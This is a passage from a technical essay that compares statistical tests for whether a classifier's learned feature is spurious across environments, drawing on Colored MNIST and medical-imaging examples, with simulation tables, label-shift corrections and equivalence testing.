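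For a binary label, the average product measures how much the probability of label 1 differs between environments, averaged over feature values. Differences of opposite sign cancel, as they do on Colored MNIST. Between e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the share of label 1 falls from 90% to 10% among green images and rises from 10% to 90% among red ones. Each colour makes up half of the images, so the average is zero. With equal samples from the two environments, the generalised covariance measure would therefore reject a pure colour classifier only about 5% of the time, however many images the user labelled. A chi-square test on predicted classes rejects the classifier easily.

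Running the measure separately within each predicted class would fix this case, but not the comparison of e = 0.6 with e = 0.4, where the red and green images within each predicted class cancel in the same way.

### Reweighting one sample

The paper's other general method gives both samples the same feature distribution, then compares them with an ordinary two-sample test. Suppose half of the training images are green but only 20% of the validation images are. If each green validation image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each red one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, the weighted validation sample is half green. Any remaining difference between the samples must then be in how the label depends on colour.

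For a continuous feature, the weight is the density ratio

r(h) = (density of feature value h in training) / (density of h in validation),

and the user has to estimate it. The test has three steps:

1. On one part of the data, estimate r. A common way is to train a classifier to predict the environment from the feature and convert its probabilities into ratios.
2. On the other part, weight each validation image by its estimated r.
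3. Compare the weighted validation pairs (feature, label) with the training pairs.

Lee and colleagues develop two kinds of comparison for the last step. In the classifier test, a classifier predicts which environment an image came from, using the feature and label together. Its weighted accuracy is 50% under the null hypothesis, so the test rejects the null hypothesis if the accuracy is clearly higher. The kernel test uses a similarity function, called a kernel, and rejects if pairs from the same environment are more alike on average than pairs from different environments. Its quadratic-time version uses every pair, so the computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

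Both comparisons require the two environments to cover the same feature values. The density ratio must not take extreme values too often, and its estimate must be accurate enough that its error is negligible compared with the sampling noise. To meet this last condition, Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% for the comparison, then rotated the split so that every part of the data was used in the comparison.

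### How the two methods perform in simulations

The paper's linear scenario has ten covariates, which stand in for the learned feature. The response is a weighted sum of four of them plus heavy-tailed noise. Under the alternative, the response is 0.5 higher in one sample for every value of the covariates. In the unbounded setting, the covariates are normally distributed and the means of four of them differ by 1 between the samples, so the density ratio is unbounded. The bounded setting cuts off every covariate at −0.5 and 0.5, which bounds the ratio. The table shows rejection rates over 500 repetitions with n = 2,000 and a nominal level of 5%.

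| Test | False rejections, unbounded | Power, unbounded | False rejections, bounded | Power, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test, quadratic-time (reweighting) | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Classifier test (reweighting) | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Generalised covariance measure (conversion) | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| RCIT (conversion) | 4.8% | 61.0% | 4.0% | 96.2% |

The kernel test's power drops sharply in the unbounded setting because a few observations receive very large weights and outweigh the rest. About 55 weighted observations there are equivalent to one unweighted observation, by the usual rule for effective sample size. The converted tests lose less power because they need no weights.

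Even with bounded ratios, the kernel test's power depended on sample size, rising from 27% at n = 200 to 64% at n = 500 and 91% at n = 1,000. RCIT was also unreliable in small samples, falsely rejecting 17% of the time at n = 200 in the unbounded setting. Li and Xie's 200 images per environment would be a poor basis for a test on ten continuous variables.

The responses in all of these simulations are continuous, so the results do not directly give the tests' power for a binary label. No test performed best in every scenario. The linear scenario favours the generalised covariance measure because the response moves in the same direction everywhere. In another scenario, where the samples differed in the effect of one covariate and in the amount of noise, the measure rejected 4.2% of the time at n = 2,000 in the unbounded setting, while RCIT rejected 98% of the time.

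Lee and colleagues also resampled two real datasets, one on diamonds with 6 covariates and one on superconductors with 81, which is closer to the 128 numbers in Li and Xie's feature. On the superconductor data, several reweighting tests rejected too many true null hypotheses when a linear logistic regression estimated the density ratio. A more flexible kernel regression reduced these false rejections considerably, but raised the kernel test's running time at n = 2,000 from 0.6 to 40 seconds. The null hypothesis in these experiments was an easy one because the response did not depend on the covariates at all. A learned feature is designed to predict the label, so errors in matching its distribution could cause more false rejections.

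### Calibration when the environments differ strongly

The simulations in which Patel found many false alarms compared five designs for invariance tests under harder conditions. They used ten covariates, 2,000 observations and five environments, with interventions that shifted a covariate's mean by 2. The response was again continuous. It followed a straight line in the linear case, kept rising along a curve in the monotone case, and levelled off in the saturating case. Patel measured false rejections on the complete set of direct causes, and power on that set plus one effect of the response.

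| Design | False rejections: linear | Monotone | Saturating | Power with an effect added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar fitted values | 49% | 50% | 24% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, groups with similar covariates | 7% | 6% | 9% | 28% |
| The same, with a further adjustment in each group | 4% | 6% | 8% | 16% |

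The power figures for the top two designs mean little, because those designs also reject true null hypotheses. Grouping by fitted values fails because cases with the same fitted value can have quite different covariates, so the environments remain unbalanced within a group. Score-level tests on a network could have the same problem, although there the user may want to condition on the score itself.

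The generalised covariance measure did much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' simulations, where it falsely rejected about 5% of the time. Patel blames the lack of overlap, which breaks the regression that predicts the environment. That explains part of the failure, but much of it came from how he fitted the regression. When he loosened the penalty that keeps the coefficients small, false rejections fell from 100% to 13%, which is still too high.

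Patel adopted the fourth design. It predicts the response with a regression flexible enough to follow curves at several scales, then sorts the cases into groups with similar covariates. Within each group, it compares the prediction errors between environments. It then shuffles the environment labels within groups to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. This leaves the relation between environment and group unchanged, so a shift in the covariates alone should not cause a rejection.

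The drawback is a power of only 28% against a set that contains an effect of the response, such as colour in Colored MNIST. This figure applies to a featurizer that has learned the causes and an effect together, such as a network that encodes both shape and colour. A classifier that used only colour would be easier to reject, since every design rejected an effect tested alone. In Patel's simulations, the causes left little variation for the effect to explain. In Colored MNIST, shape leaves a quarter of the labels unexplained and the colour link reverses between e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, so a test would probably have more power there. A subtler shortcut in a network that also uses reliable features could easily pass the test.

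### The tests of 2026

Two newer tests avoid both density ratios and groups of neighbouring cases. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one generative model in each environment to produce responses from covariates. Each model then generates responses for the other environment's covariates. If the null hypothesis is true, the generated responses should be distributed like the real ones at the same covariates.

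For a binary label, the generative model can be a classifier that predicts the label's probability, followed by a random draw with that probability. Each classifier has to predict well on the other environment's images, so the test still needs overlap between the two environments. The test is fairly tolerant of imperfect models because it multiplies the discrepancies from the two directions, which cancels the leading errors under the null hypothesis. Each model's error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a slower rate than the usual n^(−1/2).

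Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, start from flow matching, a technique for training generative models. Flow matching learns the average velocity with which random noise should move to become a realistic response. Under suitable conditions, two conditional distributions are equal exactly when their velocities are equal, so the test needs only the velocities and never generates any data. It has four main steps:

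1. Set aside part of the data. On the rest, train one network to predict the velocity and another to predict which sample a case came from.
2. For each case set aside, multiply the errors of the two predictions.
3. Check whether cases with similar inputs have products that point the same way.
4. Repeat with the parts exchanged, and combine the p-values with a Bonferroni correction.

The products are like those in the generalised covariance measure, but comparing them locally prevents opposite differences from cancelling. The two prediction errors, multiplied together, must shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so a very accurate model of one quantity can make up for a cruder model of the other.

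Zhu and Zhao compared the tests with 2,000 observations per sample and 500 repetitions. For a small shift in the mean response, their test had 65% power with 5 covariates and 62% with 100, and it falsely rejected 5% to 6% of the time. The better of Gao and colleagues' two versions had 12% and 5% power, and a density-ratio test by Hu and Lei had 45% and 32%. When only the variance of the response changed, the ranking was less clear, and Gao and colleagues' diffusion version did best with 100 covariates and three responses. A binary label's variance cannot change unless its mean does, so the comparison of means is more relevant to a two-class problem. But the mean shift was again the same for every value of the covariates, unlike the reversal in Colored MNIST.

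Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, took a more local approach, computing how unusual each response in the second sample is among cases from the first sample with similar covariates, then combining the results. Changes in the covariates' distribution do little harm if the density ratio barely varies within a neighbourhood. However, neighbours become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. If 2,000 cases are spread evenly over a single score from 0 to 1, a window of width 0.1 contains about 200 of them. With the same number of cases spread evenly in three dimensions, a cube of that width contains about 2, and in ten dimensions it almost always contains none. The method is therefore better suited to a score than to a feature vector.

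### Residual tests for a binary label

With two classes, the label's distribution given the feature is a single probability, so a user can drop the flow from Zhu and Zhao's test and replace its velocity network with an ordinary classifier. The user trains two classifiers on labelled images from both environments, one to predict the label and one to predict the environment. Both take the frozen feature as input. On held-out images, the user multiplies the two classifiers' errors for each image and compares the products locally.

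The simplest local statistic averages, over pairs of images i and j,

product_i × product_j × K(φ(x_i), φ(x_j)),

where the kernel K is large for similar features and small for different ones. For a colour classifier tested at e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the products are negative on average for one colour and positive for the other. Two images of the same colour therefore contribute a positive amount on average, and the kernel gives little weight to pairs of different colours. The total is clearly above zero, whereas the plain average of the products is not.

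Kühne and colleagues used invariance tests with a binary response on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and several sensors. Their method, stabilized classification, averages the classifiers from all sets of variables that pass the invariance test and predict well enough, so that one mistaken test matters less. With data from three environments, only one set passed both checks, consisting of the lamp settings and the readings of two sensors that nobody had manipulated. This set differed from the one implied by the device's partly known causal graph, but it matched a graph with a hidden common influence on the sensors, such as background light. The resulting classifier had the lowest error, tied with a model built on the same variables, under all but the weakest manipulations of the other sensors. This is encouraging evidence for binary labels, but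 the test used a few meaningful variables rather than 128 numbers from a network.

### Choosing a test

The user should first check that the feature's values overlap between the two environments, because a lack of overlap can invalidate every method. To do this, the user should train a classifier to predict the environment from the feature and look at its probabilities on new images. If most are near 0 or 1, there is little overlap. The user can drop images outside the shared range if the choice depends only on the feature, because this does not change the label distribution at the remaining feature values. The result then applies only to those values.

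Dividing a continuous score into narrow bands is a sensible default. The user compares label frequencies between the environments within each band and shuffles the environment labels within bands to get the p-value. Rerunning the test with narrower bands shows whether a rejection came from score differences within the original bands. A few hundred images per environment can be enough to detect a large change, but detecting a change confined to one band takes far more.

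For a feature with up to about ten dimensions, a sample of one or two thousand is a reasonable minimum. If the density ratios are moderate, the reweighted kernel test is a good choice because it can detect many kinds of change. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 2,000 validation images have an effective sample size of only 50, a converted test or a residual test is safer.

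For a feature with 128 dimensions, the tentative recommendation is a residual test with flexible classifiers and at least 2,000 labelled images from each environment. It is tentative because the evidence at that scale comes mostly from simulations with simple relationships. With fewer than about 1,000 images, the user will usually learn more from testing the score or the predicted class. Compressing the feature to a few dimensions also helps, but it changes the hypothesis being tested, as any coarsening does.

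The user can check any test's calibration on the actual features by fitting one model of the label given the feature to both environments together, drawing artificial labels from it for every image, and running the whole test several hundred times with fresh labels. The null hypothesis is true for these labels, while the shift in the features is real, so a test that rejects much more than 5% of the time is unsuitable. Repeating the procedure with validation labels drawn from a deliberately altered model gives an estimate of power. The check is only as good as the fitted model, and Patel warns that data cannot establish calibration when the true shape of the relationship is unknown. But the check would expose a failure as large as the 49% and 100% in his comparison.

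## What a rejection shows, and how a sound feature can fail

If the test is well calibrated, a rejection is evidence that images with the same prediction have a different mix of true labels in the two environments. To conclude that the model relies on a spurious feature, the user must also assume that a causal feature would have passed the test.

Li and Xie draw a stronger conclusion from a rejection. They write that a validation environment gives "enough reason to reject the feature learned in the training environment", and that after a significant result "Assumption 1 holds", meaning that the trained model is based on the spurious feature. Their Proposition 1 doesn't justify this. It guarantees that some environment can expose a spurious feature, but doesn't rule out that a causal feature could fail too.

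Two assumptions in their causal model close most of this gap. In Assumption 2, a fixed rule turns the causal feature into a label, and noise then flips the label with probability q, which is the same in every environment and for every value of the causal feature. In Assumption 3, environments differ only through interventions on the causal and spurious features. The label distribution given the causal feature is therefore the same in every environment, so a feature that fails the test can't be the causal feature alone.

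Colored MNIST meets these conditions by construction. Benchmark designers often make similar assumptions. For example, *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the relevant features and the label have the same joint distribution in training and testing. Real environments can break these assumptions in at least three ways, which can make a sound feature fail.

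### A change in how common the label is

Suppose a model detects a disease from scans. It flags 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The training hospital and a second hospital each scan 1,000 patients.

| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 100 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 450 | 90 |
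| Flagged, without the disease | 50 | 90 |
| Precision of flagged scans | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model classifies scans equally well in both hospitals, but its precision falls from 90% to 50% because the disease is rarer in the second. With 200 flagged scans from each hospital, the two-sample chi-square statistic would be about 76, far above the cut-off.

Differences this large occur in practice. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 masses were malignant in the Duke test data, 27 of 103 in the Emory data and 447 of 449 in the iCAD data. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision for malignant masses of about 89% at Duke and 76% at Emory. Its "benign" predictions would be right about 91% of the time at Duke but only 4% of the time in iCAD, because iCAD has almost no benign masses.

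A change in label frequency does not always cause a rejection. In Colored MNIST, for example, shape remains invariant when digits from 0 to 4 become more common. Whether the change causes a rejection depends on the direction of causation between image and label. To determine that direction, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photo of a mole could change a dermatologist's visual judgement that the mole looks suspicious, so the image causes that label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the mole's appearance. When the label is a biopsy result, the distribution of appearances given the disease is stable, but precision changes with the prevalence of the disease.

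Li and Xie's model rules out this false alarm by assuming that the causal feature is the label's only direct cause and that no environment intervenes on the label. These assumptions are plausible when annotators label images by looking at them, but not for most diagnoses confirmed by a laboratory. In those cases even a tumour's outline is an effect of the label, so it is spurious by Li and Xie's definition. Rejecting the outline would be formally correct but unhelpful, because the scan contains no causal feature that could replace it.

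### A change in the mix of cases within a predicted class

Some images are harder than others. Suppose that, among the images a model assigns to class 1, the label is 1 for 60% of borderline cases and 95% of clear ones, in both environments. If 20% of the images are borderline in training and 80% are in validation, precision falls:

- training: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%;
- validation: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

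With 200 images from each environment, the two-sample statistic would be about 25, even though the relation between image and label has not changed. If the model gives borderline cases a score of 0.6 and clear ones 0.95, a score-level test would not reject.

Assumption 2 excludes this case by requiring the noise to be independent of the causal feature. A borderline image must then be no more likely to have a surprising label than a clear one, which is rarely plausible for photographs or scans. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, point out that one can treat information missing from the input as label noise. A blurred scan lacks more information than a sharp one, so the noise rate depends on the image.

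A model that has learned the causal feature imperfectly can fail even when the noise is constant. If a network classifies digits by shape but misreads slanted handwriting, its precision will fall in an environment with more slanted digits. Castro and colleagues also warn that a model too simple for its task can introduce spurious dependencies when the population changes. Li and Xie doubt that FMI suits cases of covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes, but they don't extend that doubt to their test.

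The mix can also change in something the input does not record, such as smoking in the earlier example of a model that predicts heart attacks from age alone. If 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers in one age group have a heart attack, and smokers make up 20% of that group in one town and 60% in another, the group's risk is 8% in the first town and 14% in the second. The model would fail the test, even though age is a cause of heart attacks. Li and Xie exclude this case by assuming no hidden variables.

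### A change in how the labels are produced

Suppose a network classifies Colored MNIST by shape, but the second environment flips 35% of the preliminary labels instead of 25%. The network's precision falls from 75% to 65%. A two-sample test with 200 images per environment would reject about 59% of the time, and with thousands of images it would almost always reject.

Outside benchmarks, the cause may be less experienced annotators or a new definition. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, which doctors redefined in terms of organ dysfunction instead of inflammation. A model trained on the old definition may fail against the new labels even if its features describe patients as well as before. Similarly, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases under other codes,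 such as pneumonia.

Assumption 2 rules this out by fixing the noise rate, and Assumption 3 does so by allowing interventions only on the features. Both assumptions are plausible if one team labels both samples, but doubtful if each site uses its own staff to label. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* addresses this failure of ordinary invariance and proposes another stable relation, which uses an additional feature to capture the intervention on the label.

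Noisy labels also make a genuine shortcut more likely. Qiao and Low study linear classifiers with enough parameters to memorise their training data. Such a classifier can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, or learn the stable features and memorise the noisy labels. Training favours the solution with smaller weights. In their theorem, the shortcut wins if its own weights are smaller than those of the stable features by a margin proportional to

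n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the strength of the spurious correlation and η is the noise rate. Raising the noise from 0 to 25% halves the margin. Their experiments on real data gave no clear evidence that methods designed to resist this effect beat ERM. Still, a user with noisy labels should not assume that noise explains the whole rejection.

### An order of checks after a rejection

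Once the user has confirmed that the reference sample was held out and the test was calibrated, a sensible order is:

1. Compare the label frequencies in the two environments, and compare the model's predictions among images with the same true label.
2. Adjust the training reference to the new label frequencies and repeat the test.
3. Compare the environments within groups that share the same value of the suspected causal feature.
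4. Have one team relabel a sample from both environments.
5. Alter the suspected spurious feature in the images and see whether the predictions change.

Relabelling should come first if the labels in the two environments are known to come from different annotators or definitions, because the first three checks rely on the labels as given.

**Label frequencies.** If only the prevalence has changed, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. To estimate them from images sampled within each predicted class, a user must weight the results by how often the model predicts that class. In the second hospital, the model flags 18% of patients, and half of those have the disease. It clears the other 82%, of whom about 1.2% have the disease. The prevalence is therefore 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2%, or about 10%, and sensitivity is about 90%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends on the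 few missed cases. Finding one case among 200 cleared patients would imply a sensitivity of 96%, while finding four would imply 85%.

To repeat the test, the user weights each held-out training image by its label's new frequency divided by the old one. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for patients with the disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the rest. Among 200 flagged training scans, the 180 with the disease have a total weight of 180 × 0.2 = 36, and the 20 without it have a total weight of 20 × 1.8 = 36. The expected precision in the second hospital is therefore 50%, as observed. If the observed precision were 40%, the change in prevalence would explain 40 points of the fall from 90% and leave ten unexplained.

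*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also recommends testing for a change in label frequency first. If labels are scarce, the paper suggests estimating the new prevalence p from the model's predictions alone. In the example, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and setting this equal to 18% gives p = 10%. This estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so it can't be used to check whether they have.

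A feature can be unsound even when a change in prevalence explains the rejection. A classifier that uses only colour at e = 0.1 also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If a second sample kept that colour rule but had label 1 for only 10% of the images, the classifier's precision would also fall from 90% to 50%, and the adjusted test would pass it. The two environments would then be uninformative about colour, and the user would need another environment.

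In the example with borderline images, the two environments differ in their mix of cases. A grader who cannot see the labels or the environment could sort each predicted class into borderline and clear cases, and precision would then match between environments within each group. Alternatively, the user can weight the validation images to match the training mix, giving borderline cases a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and clear cases a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This restores the precision of 88%, but the 200 weighted images carry only as much information as about 62 unweighted ones.

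If a feature is a genuine shortcut, the difference between environments remains after controlling for the causal feature. In Colored MNIST, the causal feature is shape. Among green images of digits from 0 to 4, the share with label 1 is 96.4% at e = 0.1 and 25% at e = 0.9.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) formalises the comparison by splitting a change in average loss into two parts. The first is the change that would occur if only the mix of inputs changed and each input kept its old expected loss. The second comes from changes in the label distribution given the inputs. In the borderline example, the error rate rises from 12% to 33%, and the first part accounts for all 21 percentage points. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether either part causes a large loss in any sizeable subgroup, then looks for a few variables that could explain it.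 SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when a test fails to reject it, so a small sample can leave many candidates.

**Labelling.** The user can have one team relabel a random sample from each predicted class in both environments, without seeing the old labels or the predictions. If shape has a precision of 65% under the second site's labels but 75% under the original team's labels for the same images, the labelling explains the fall. Castro and colleagues see no general statistical correction for this kind of shift and recommend calibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

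Measuring equipment needs a similar check. In a fictional case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because its monitors give different readings for the same patient. Reweighting the data doesn't help, but calibrating the monitors does. A model's outputs can miss such changes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of detecting changes in the mix of mammography scanners, using 250 exams. Comparing the model's outputs detected 25% of the changes, while comparing image features from trained encoders detected at least 80%.

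These causes often occur together. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) examines a skin-condition model trained on American cases and tested on Colombian ones. The researchers tested each part of the data in turn, weighting the samples to balance the variables that cause it. The Colombian patients were older. After adjustment for age and sex, three of 27 condition categories differed in frequency, and the images differed even after further adjustment for the condition. The researchers warn that such tests can reveal problems but can't establish that a feature is invariant, since they may lack power and depend on an assumed causal graph.

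### Purely spurious and mixed features

Even if the user has ruled out every false alarm, a rejection doesn't show that the model uses only the spurious feature. Li and Xie acknowledge that the learned feature might be a mixture, but they ignore this possibility when they conclude that Assumption 1 holds. The table compares three networks on Colored MNIST, assuming that the choice between colour and shape doesn't depend on the label.

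| When colour and shape disagree, the network follows | Precision at e = 0.1 | Precision at e = 0.9 | Predictions that change if the digit is recoloured | Predictions that change if the shape is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour every time | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Each half of the time | 82.5% | 42.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape every time | 75% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

With 200 images per environment, the two-sample statistic would be about 68 even for the second network. Both networks would have p-values of practically zero, so the test decision alone can't distinguish them. The size of the fall in accuracy is more informative. A network that used shape half of the time should score about 42.5% at e = 0.9. Li and Xie's ERM model scored 10.1%, so its decisions followed colour almost completely.

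Editing the images gives more direct evidence. The last two columns show the effect of changing the colour but keeping the shape, and of replacing a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9 in the same colour. Outside such benchmarks, a user might move a cow onto sand or cover a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The edits need to look natural, because a network may also react to traces of the editing.

Li and Xie used a different kind of evidence, heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. They report that these regions were distinctive parts of the digits under FMI, such as the loops in 6 and 8, and areas irrelevant to shape under ERM. This is weak evidence on Colored MNIST because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights a loop does not show whether the network used the loop's outline or its colour.

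A mixture may also be present in the featurizer but not in the decisions. To find out, the user can freeze the featurizer and train a new classifier on images coloured by a coin toss. If this classifier reaches about 75% accuracy on new images, the featurizer has retained shape, and retraining the last layers may be enough. Qiao and Low cite two 2022 studies which argue that ERM often learns adequate representations, so retraining is worth trying before discarding a whole network.

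If the inputs are named variables rather than pixels, the user can look for the ones responsible. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces SGShift, which corrects the old model using as few features as possible to recover its performance in the new environment. If the correction for a pneumonia model involved only the antibiotic prescription, the user could remove that variable and keep the rest. SGShift identifies where the relationship changed, but the user still has to work out whether prescribing, labelling or something else caused it.

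### Adapting the model instead of discarding the feature

In Li and Xie's workflow, a rejection leads to retraining with FMI. In the hospital example, it is simpler to keep the model and adjust its probabilities for the new prevalence. At the training hospital, a flagged patient had 9:1 odds of having the disease. The prior odds have since fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so the flagged patient's odds are now 9 × 1/9, or 1:1, which gives the correct probability of 50%. The user needs only the new prevalence to make this correction.

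Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend this idea to features usually called spurious. They argue that such a feature can carry useful information about the local population, and that discarding it wastes that information. Their method trains a model to predict both the label y and the nuisance feature z, such as colour, from the image x. In a new environment it adjusts the probabilities:

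P_new(y, z | x) ∝ P_train(y, z | x) × P_new(y, z) / P_train(y, z).

The method estimates the new frequencies P_new(y, z) from unlabelled images. It starts with the training frequencies, calculates the adjusted probabilities for every new image, averages them to get better frequencies, and repeats until they settle. Summing each image's adjusted probabilities over z then gives the prediction for y.

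At e = 0.9 on the Colored MNIST used here, an ideal version would learn that the relationship between colour and label had reversed and reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for an unadapted colour classifier. At e = 0.5, where colour is uninformative, it would do no better than shape. Sun and colleagues likewise found that adapted models ranked cases better than invariant ones except where label and nuisance feature were nearly independent. They tested this on their own version of the dataset and on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the nuisance feature was the patient's sex.

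Results on other datasets were mixed. Average accuracy was higher with adaptation than with ERM on WaterBirds (95.2% vs. 93.2%), but lower on a set of online comments (85.0% vs. 88.0%). The method needs well-calibrated probabilities and training data that record the nuisance feature, so it can't correct for a shortcut nobody has identified.

Its central assumption is that images with the same label and nuisance feature look the same in both environments. A new scanner can violate this assumption. Suppose prevalence stays at 50%, but the scanner produces fainter images, so the model flags 30% of patients instead of 50%. The earlier formula would give an estimated prevalence of 25%, and the user would lower a correct score of 90% to 75%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift when the images have changed can severely damage calibration.

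Adaptation is therefore the better response when the checks point to a change in frequencies and the user can estimate those frequencies wherever the model will run. A hospital that processes hundreds of scans a week could estimate them, but an app that receives single photographs from unknown places could not, so a model that avoids the unstable feature would suit the app better. Sun and colleagues add that rules on equal treatment may forbid using a feature such as sex, even where it would improve predictions.

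## What a pass shows, and whether to keep the ERM model

Li and Xie write that an insignificant result suggests that the features ERM has found "are the causal ones", which makes FMI unnecessary. Because the FMI feature passed at e = 0.9, they likewise conclude that FMI extracts the true feature, although they treat this as an open question in their appendix. They also concede in their introduction that invariance doesn't always imply causality.

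A pass means only that the test found no difference. At least four situations can produce one.

| Reason for the pass | Would a larger sample lead to a rejection? | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is causal | No | It also passes where the suspected spurious link is known to have changed |
| The environment is uninformative | No | A model trained on the suspected feature alone passes too |
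| There are too few images | Yes | The confidence interval includes the gap expected of a model that uses the shortcut |
| Changes cancel within a predicted class | No, not at that level | A score-level test, or a test within subgroups, finds a difference |

The comparisons that passed in Li and Xie's tests include e = 0.8 with e = 0.7, where the sample may have been too small, and e = 0.6 with e = 0.4, where the effects of colour cancel.

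Cancellation also happens in larger benchmarks. Researchers often find that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution are also more accurate on a shifted one, and take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the pattern can come from pooling different kinds of examples. Their search method finds coherent subsets of the shifted data where the pattern does not hold. A user could look for such subsets after a pass, but would need new images to confirm any they found, because the search selects for bad results.

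Even a perfect match between two environments, with no sampling error, would not prove that a feature is causal. A match comes close to proof in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different colour-flip rates are enough to determine which representations are invariant across the whole family of environments. With more spurious features, two environments can be too few. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. A model trained by ERM in one environment would pass the test with such a combination of spurious features only by chance, but a method that trains on both environments could select for one.

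### How much a pass should change one's mind

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the learned feature is spurious, and a 60% chance that the second environment is informative about it. The test has a power of 0.9 in an informative environment and a significance level of 0.05. In 200 such cases, the user would expect 100 spurious features and 100 causal ones.

- Of the 100 spurious features, 60 meet an informative environment, where the test rejects 54 and passes 6. The other 40 meet an uninformative one, where it rejects 2 and passes 38.
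- Of the 100 causal features, the test rejects 5 and passes 95.

Of the 139 features that pass, 44 are spurious, so a pass lowers the probability that a feature is spurious only from 50% to about 32%. Of the 61 that are rejected, 56 are spurious, so a rejection raises that probability from 50% to about 92%.

The second figure is sensitive to other shifts, such as a change in how common the label is. If these make the test reject causal features 24% of the time, there are 80 rejections and the probability after a rejection drops to 70%. A pass also becomes less reassuring, because a smaller share of passes comes from causal features.

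| Change to the example | Probability that the feature is spurious after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Power of 100% instead of 90% | 29% |
| 90% chance that the environment is informative | 16% |
| 20% chance that the environment is informative | 45% |
| Passes in two environments, each with an independent 60% chance of being informative | 18% |
| Prior probability of 90% that the feature is spurious | 81% |
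| Causal features rejected 24% of the time | 37% |

Labelling more images from the same environment barely helps, because 38 of the 44 false passes occur in uninformative environments. Finding an environment where the suspected link has changed helps much more.

The 60% figure may be too high for an environment that nobody chose for this purpose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that most lack the shifts that would make reliance on spurious features harmful. Their criterion differs slightly from Li and Xie's, because a spurious link that becomes stronger does no harm but can still make the test reject. However, if datasets that researchers assembled to study distribution shift often lack a revealing shift, a user shouldn't assume that the next hospital's data will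 contain one.

### Equivalence testing: making the model prove itself

The ordinary test keeps the ERM model unless it detects a difference between the environments, so a model can pass because the sample is too small to reveal one. An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the precisions in the two environments differ by at least a stated margin δ, and the model passes only if the data reject that hypothesis.

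*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for comparing medical models between groups of patients, and calls it an error to conclude that a model is fair because a test found no significant difference. The standard procedure, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake, consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test must rule out a fall in precision of 5 points or more, and the other a rise of 5 points or more. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

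If the true precision is p in both environments, the formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives the number of images per environment for 80% power:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / δ².

For a precision of 90% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 617 for each predicted class. At that size, the model passes if the observed precisions differ by less than about 2.2 points. A shape classifier on Colored MNIST has a precision of 75%, which varies more from sample to sample, so it would need about 1,285 images. With Li and Xie's 200 images, a model with 90% precision in both environments would pass only about 2% of the time. Their sample is large enough for a margin of about 9 points.

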